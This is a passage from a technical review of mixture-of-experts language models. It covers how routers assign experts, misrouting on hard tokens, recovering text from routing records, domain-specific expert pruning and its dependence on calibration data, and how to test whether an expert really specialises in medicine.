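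Experts developed weak preferences for particular MMLU subjects when the router assigned whole texts to them, but not when it assigned individual tokens. These preferences hardly depended on what the router had learned, since a router frozen at its random starting weights produced similar preferences and had about as good a perplexity as a trained one.

| Router | Whole text | Each token |
|---|---|---|
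| Trained | 10.67 | 9.91 |
| Frozen at random weights | 10.60 | 9.81 |
| New random weights at every step | 11.69 | 11.75 |

The experts therefore need a consistent rule for dividing the inputs, but at this scale almost any consistent one works, because the rest of the model can adapt its hidden states to a frozen router. This may not hold for larger models, since Gu and colleagues found that frozen random routers made predictions worse in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts.

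Later work has mostly looked for a compromise. *Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) shares a fixed number of expert selections across a text, so some tokens get more experts than others. Each token still has its own selection, so the paper does not repeat the test, despite its title. *EMO* comes closer to repeating it, at a much larger scale. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document by averaging its tokens' softmax probabilities, and each token then selects its eight experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random between 8 and all 127 routed experts. This worked only with wide load balancing, because narrow balancing pushed each document's tokens out of their pool and made training unstable.

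In the resulting model, groups of experts correspond to subjects such as mathematics, whereas groups in an ordinary model trained on the same data correspond more to prepositions or punctuation. Grouping experts by subject makes each expert's subject more consistent, but it also makes the routing of common words depend more on context. If biology and law have separate experts, the router must send "the" to different experts in biology and legal texts.

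### Stable roles and better predictions

Wide balancing improved both specialisation and performance, but it also removed a restriction on the router, which alone could explain the better predictions. *EMO* partly separates the effect of specialisation from that of a freer router, because it increases specialisation by adding a restriction. This did not make the model better overall. With all experts available, it scored slightly below the matched ordinary model on four of five sets of tests, including school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%), and slightly above it on the fifth, MMLU.

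Falke and colleagues found that forcing every token onto the experts for its language gave worse predictions than learned routing. Forcing only the half of tokens most typical of one language, and letting the router choose for the rest, gave better predictions than any learned router they tried. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so experts dedicated to one language help little with them. When the researchers capped the number of tokens an expert could accept, as hardware limits can require, the best models had evenly used but less specialised experts.

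Different routing designs can also lead to similar quality. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a companion to *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, compared five routers that select experts by angle, in models of about 80 million parameters. Their perplexities ranged from 33.93 to 34.72, within the paper's equivalence margin of 1. That margin is about 3% of the perplexities measured, so the test could miss an effect the size of the 1.6% gain from wide balancing in Qiu and colleagues' smallest model.

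Stable roles have a clearer practical benefit when a model has to run with little memory. *EMO* lost about 1 percentage point on subject tests when run with only the most relevant quarter of its experts, and about 3 points with an eighth. The ordinary model lost 10 and 15 points respectively. A single worked example from a subject was enough to identify which of *EMO*'s experts to keep.

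## What can be inferred from a routing decision

*EMO*'s training makes it easy to tell which experts a subject needs. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, yet people draw similar conclusions from ordinary models' routing records. They assume that the selected expert was the best one for the token, that a record reveals a text's topic but not its words, or that a developer can delete any expert that isn't used on a sample of medical text.

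### Whether the router picked the best experts

In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the experts a router selected with alternatives that would have used the same amount of compute. They started with correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. For one token at a time, they took the 32 highest-scoring experts in a layer, added random noise to their scores, and kept the new top eight. They did this 32 times, ran the rest of the model with each set, and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

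They then sorted the tokens by this probability, averaged over the 32 alternative sets. The table shows the results for the last layer.

| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% ("confident") | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50% to 90% ("ambiguous") | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
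| 50% or less ("fragile") | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The router's set would be expected to be the best of the 33 sets for 3% of tokens by chance. It was the best far more often on confident tokens, but nearly any set would have been good enough for them. *Router Drift Control* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which two experts have the same output for a token, so selecting either one leads to the same prediction. The choice mattered much more on fragile tokens, and the router almost never selected the best set for them.

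The other three models also did badly on fragile tokens. The best set raised the probability of the next token by 11.8 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, 20.8 in OLMoE and 24.9 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Alignment on confident tokens varied between models, although Yoon and colleagues describe routers as well aligned on them. The router's set was the best for 43.0% of confident tokens in OLMoE, 13.9% in gpt-oss-20b and 4.6% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which is barely above chance.

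Their explanation is that training never compares the selected experts with the alternatives. Let $C$ be the loss on the next token. If the model rescales its routing weights to sum to one, the gradient for expert $j$'s score is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} g_j\,\nabla_y C \cdot \big(E_j(h) - y\big) & \text{if } j \in S,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore raises a selected expert's score when moving the layer's output $y$ towards that expert's output would lower the loss. For an expert outside $S$, the model never computes $E_j(h)$, so the router cannot learn whether that expert would have helped. In OLMoE, which does not rescale its weights, the scores of unselected experts also receive a gradient, but that gradient does not contain $E_j(h)$. Load balancing can cause the router to send tokens to other experts, but it depends only on traffic and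 probabilities, not on how well an expert would have handled a particular token.

The comparison makes the router look worse than it is, because the best set of experts is identified after the next word is known, while the router has to choose before. Suppose "so" and "thus" would both continue a solution well. One set might assign a higher probability to "so" and another to "thus", and the set that matches the word in the solution will look best. The router's set was also among the top ten of the 33 for 36.7% of fragile tokens in Qwen3's last layer, compared with 30.3% by chance, so its choices there were unremarkable rather than bad.

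Yoon and colleagues avoided this hindsight by testing on new problems. They trained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer sets of experts that had lowered the loss on hard tokens in about 2,000 correct solutions. Both Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20b became slightly more likely to solve competition problems when given several attempts at each, so the original routers were missing some useful choices. Nobody has yet tested the explanation directly by training a model from the start with the missing comparison.

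The router's selection is still informative. The study drew all its alternatives from the router's 32 highest-ranked experts, a quarter of those in each Qwen3 layer, so it does not show that low-ranked experts would have done as well. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, replacing the router's choices harmed performance far more than giving the selected experts equal weights. A selected expert is probably better suited to the token than most others in its layer, but may not be the best available, especially when the next word is hard to predict.

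### How much of the text a record contains

In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed most of the words in short passages from the web, using the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected in all 24 layers. Routing therefore reflects much more than a text's subject, though counts by domain can hide this because they reduce thousands of routing decisions to a few totals. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend that operators protect routing records as carefully as the text itself. They did not test how much of the text could be reconstructed from only some of the layers.

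This is consistent with the evidence that context affects routing. A word can take many routes and still be identifiable, as long as other words seldom take the same ones. The surrounding words also help identify it, because language is predictable.

Recovering words from routing decisions requires combining information from many expert selections, so it does not show that individual experts have roles a person could identify from the record. A layer of gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 combinations, or at most 15.1 bits of information. Identifying one of the model's 201,088 vocabulary items can take 17.6 bits. A single expert's selection provides far less information than the whole layer's selection. If the router selects an expert for one token in eight, learning whether it was selected provides 0.54 bits on average.

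The hash-routed layers in *DeepSeek-V4* show that routing decisions can reveal which tokens were processed even if the experts don't specialise in related tokens. The larger model selects 6 of 384 experts, which allows more than four trillion combinations, so a hash function could give nearly every vocabulary item its own combination. Anyone with the lookup table could then recover almost the whole text from one layer's routing decisions. But the items sent to a given expert in that layer might have nothing in common except their hash values.

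The same reasoning applies to topics. A program that identifies medical text from a routing record may be adding up slight preferences in hundreds of experts, none of which specialises in medicine.

### Deleting the experts that a domain seems not to use

Expert pruning tests the third assumption in practice. To save memory, a developer runs a small calibration set of texts through the model, scores the experts, and deletes those with the lowest scores. The router then chooses among the rest.

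In these studies, "unused" experts are those low in the ranking, and the deleted experts usually do receive some tokens. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) ran 3.15 million tokens, about 70% of them from coding samples, through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and every expert in every layer received some of them.

In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) used 25 examples from each domain to choose which half of DeepSeek-R1's 256 experts per layer to delete. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

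| Experts kept | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Medicine (USMLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 |
| Half, chosen for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 |
| Half, chosen for coding | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
| Half, chosen for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 |

The model lost little or no performance in the domain it was pruned for, but a lot in most others. Deleting three quarters of the experts did more harm, even in the chosen domain. Scores fell only to 72.8% in mathematics but to 26.6% in medicine.

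These results depended on more than routing counts. Dong and colleagues scored expert $i$ by

$$\sum_t g_i(t)\,\|E_i(h_t)\|\,\big(1 - \cos(h_t,\; h_t + y_t)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is the combined output of the routed experts. An expert scores highly if it makes large contributions to tokens whose hidden states the experts redirect strongly. When Dong and colleagues instead kept the half that the router selected most often, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 19.3%. Ranking by total routing weight gave 70.1%. In DeepSeek-R1, then, an expert's low count was a poor reason to delete it.

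The best way to rank experts for deletion also differs between models. Jha tested the score from *REAP the Experts* (2025), which multiplies an expert's routing weight by the length of its output vector and averages the result over the tokens the expert receives. This score worked best on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B solved 12.8 percentage points more of the coding problems when Jha ranked experts by total routing weight instead. However, that ranking failed completely on the Qwen model when Jha deleted more experts.

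Removing half of Qwen3.6's experts raised perplexity by 2.1% on code and by 131% on general chat. The share of coding problems the model solved rose from 89.0% to 89.6% on one set but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on another, so "code" was too broad a description of what the pruning had preserved.

Jha also tried favouring experts that mattered much more for code than for general text when choosing which to keep. The more this preference influenced the ranking, the worse the pruned model became. Writing code evidently depends on many experts that also matter for other text, so the experts most specific to code are not the same as those most important for it.

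Deleting experts provides good evidence, however, that their importance differs between domains. Dong and colleagues deleted only the experts that ranked in the top half for one domain but not for the two others they compared. Accuracy in that domain fell by 9.8 points for mathematics, 6.6 for code and 11.8 for science, but it changed by at most 2.3 points in the other domains. This doesn't show that each expert has a single job, because the test deleted them as a group.

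A pruned model's success in a domain is also weak evidence that the deleted experts had no role there. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues (2026) pruned four models using 128 biomedical examples, and repeated the procedure with three different samples. Deleting a random half of the experts reduced gpt-oss-20b's performance on biomedical writing and extraction tasks by 75.1%, but Qwen3.6's by only 18.8%. Much of Qwen3.6 was therefore dispensable for these tasks, whichever experts were deleted. Using the biomedical examples to choose which experts to delete preserved nearly all of Qwen3.6's performance on the same tasks. Outside biomedicine, both performance and factual reliability declined quickly.

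### How far the result depends on the sample

A few examples are enough to choose which experts to keep, if they resemble the later task. Dong and colleagues found that five coding examples identified over 90% of the experts that a larger sample would keep, and 25 identified 99%. The experts selected using four sets of competition mathematics problems overlapped by at least 84%. Two random selections of half the experts would overlap by about 50%, so these figures are high, but not as high as they first appear.

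The type of text matters more than the number of examples. When Dong and colleagues calibrated DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics questions together with the model's own answers, it scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. It scored 66.0% with the questions alone, 29.3% with mathematical text of the kind used in pre-training, and zero with general web text. For coding in DeepSeek-V3, calibrating on the questions alone gave a score of 15.0%, compared with 47.9% for the answers alone.

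*Training-Free Halving* compares how the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rank on code and on Wikipedia text. The half ranked highest on code handled 81.3% of the routing for code. The half ranked highest on Wikipedia text handled only 38.0% of the routing for code, less than the 50% expected from a random half. The two halves shared 58 of their 128 experts, while two random halves would share 64 on average.

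Other studies found much less sensitivity to calibration data. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept 24 of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts per layer and found no consistent benefit from larger calibration sets. With moderate pruning, English calibration text also worked well for six other languages. In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), switching the calibration domain replaced about a quarter of the chosen experts but changed final accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 percentage points.

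The difference probably comes from how much the researchers deleted and what they tested. Salim and colleagues found that a mismatch in language mattered more as they deleted more experts. They also relied heavily on multiple-choice tests, where deletion may do less harm than it does to writing a program or a long proof. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* reports a large effect from pruning neurons instead of whole experts. With half the neurons in Qwen3's experts deleted, the model solved 4.0% of a set of programming problems after calibration on eleven kinds of text, and 66.8% after calibration on only the five that involved generating text.

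A developer can therefore often delete low-ranked experts for a particular task after calibrating on similar prompts and answers, but calibrating on a sample of "medical text" does not justify deleting experts from a model meant to handle everything a doctor might ask.

### Testing the label "medical expert"

Suppose someone claims, based on a routing count, that expert 12 in layer 20 is the medical expert in a model that selects 8 of 128 experts per layer. These figures are invented.

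**Base rate.** Even routing would send the expert 6.25% of tokens. Suppose it receives 20% of the tokens in medical text. If it also receives 19% of those in law and fiction, it is just a busy expert. If it receives 5% elsewhere, it does favour medicine, but most of its work may still be on other subjects. When 2% of all text is medical, the medical share of the expert's tokens is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.20}{0.02 \times 0.20 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 7.5\%.$$

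The label would then describe a preference, not the expert's main job.

**Vocabulary.** The researcher next takes the words that occur in both medical and other text and compares how often the expert receives each one, giving each word the same weight in both. If the expert receives 6% of the occurrences of "the", "with" and "after" in medical text and 5% elsewhere, most of its preference for medical text comes from words such as "tumour". It may specialise in medical vocabulary, a role that could be stable but would depend little on the surrounding text.

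A researcher can test whether an expert responds to words or to their subject by putting the same sentence in different contexts. "The stroke was weak on the left side" could follow a paragraph about a patient or one about a swimmer. If the router selects expert 12 equally often in both cases, the expert responds to the words and not to the subject. The test needs several paragraphs on each subject, because selection may also vary within a subject. If it varies as much between two medical paragraphs as between medicine and swimming, the cause is probably something else, such as sentence structure. If the difference between medicine and swimming appears with exam questions but not with clinical notes, the expert may be responding to the format.

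An expert's largest outputs may not represent most of the tokens it receives. For example, the 20 snippets with the largest outputs might all name drugs, while a random sample of 200 tokens routed to the expert contains 30 medical terms, 60 closing brackets and 110 tokens with no clear theme. The expert would then be polysemantic, with medicine as its strongest use but not its only one. If its output for the brackets is close to zero, the label "medicine" might still describe most of its effect on the model, but it would not describe most of the tokens the router sends it.

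An expert that is often selected in medical questions but rarely in the model's answers may help recognise the questions rather than supply medical knowledge. The opposite pattern would suggest a role in generating answers, which a study of prompts alone would miss. Wang and colleagues found experts in the last layers of gpt-oss-20b that hardly mattered for prompts but did matter for answers, so an expert rarely selected in prompts may still have a medical role.

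Finally, the researcher removes expert 12 and, in a separate control run, removes instead another expert from layer 20 with similar traffic and output size. If medical answers get no worse than in the control run, expert 12 may have no special role in medicine, or other experts may be able to replace it. Removing it together with the experts most like it would help to distinguish these explanations. If legal answers get worse by as much as medical ones, its role is more general than the label. If only medical answers get worse, the model depends on it for medicine, and the researcher can then force the router to use it on neutral text to see whether medical words become more likely. If they do not, the label could still be right, because the expert may have that effect only on medical input.
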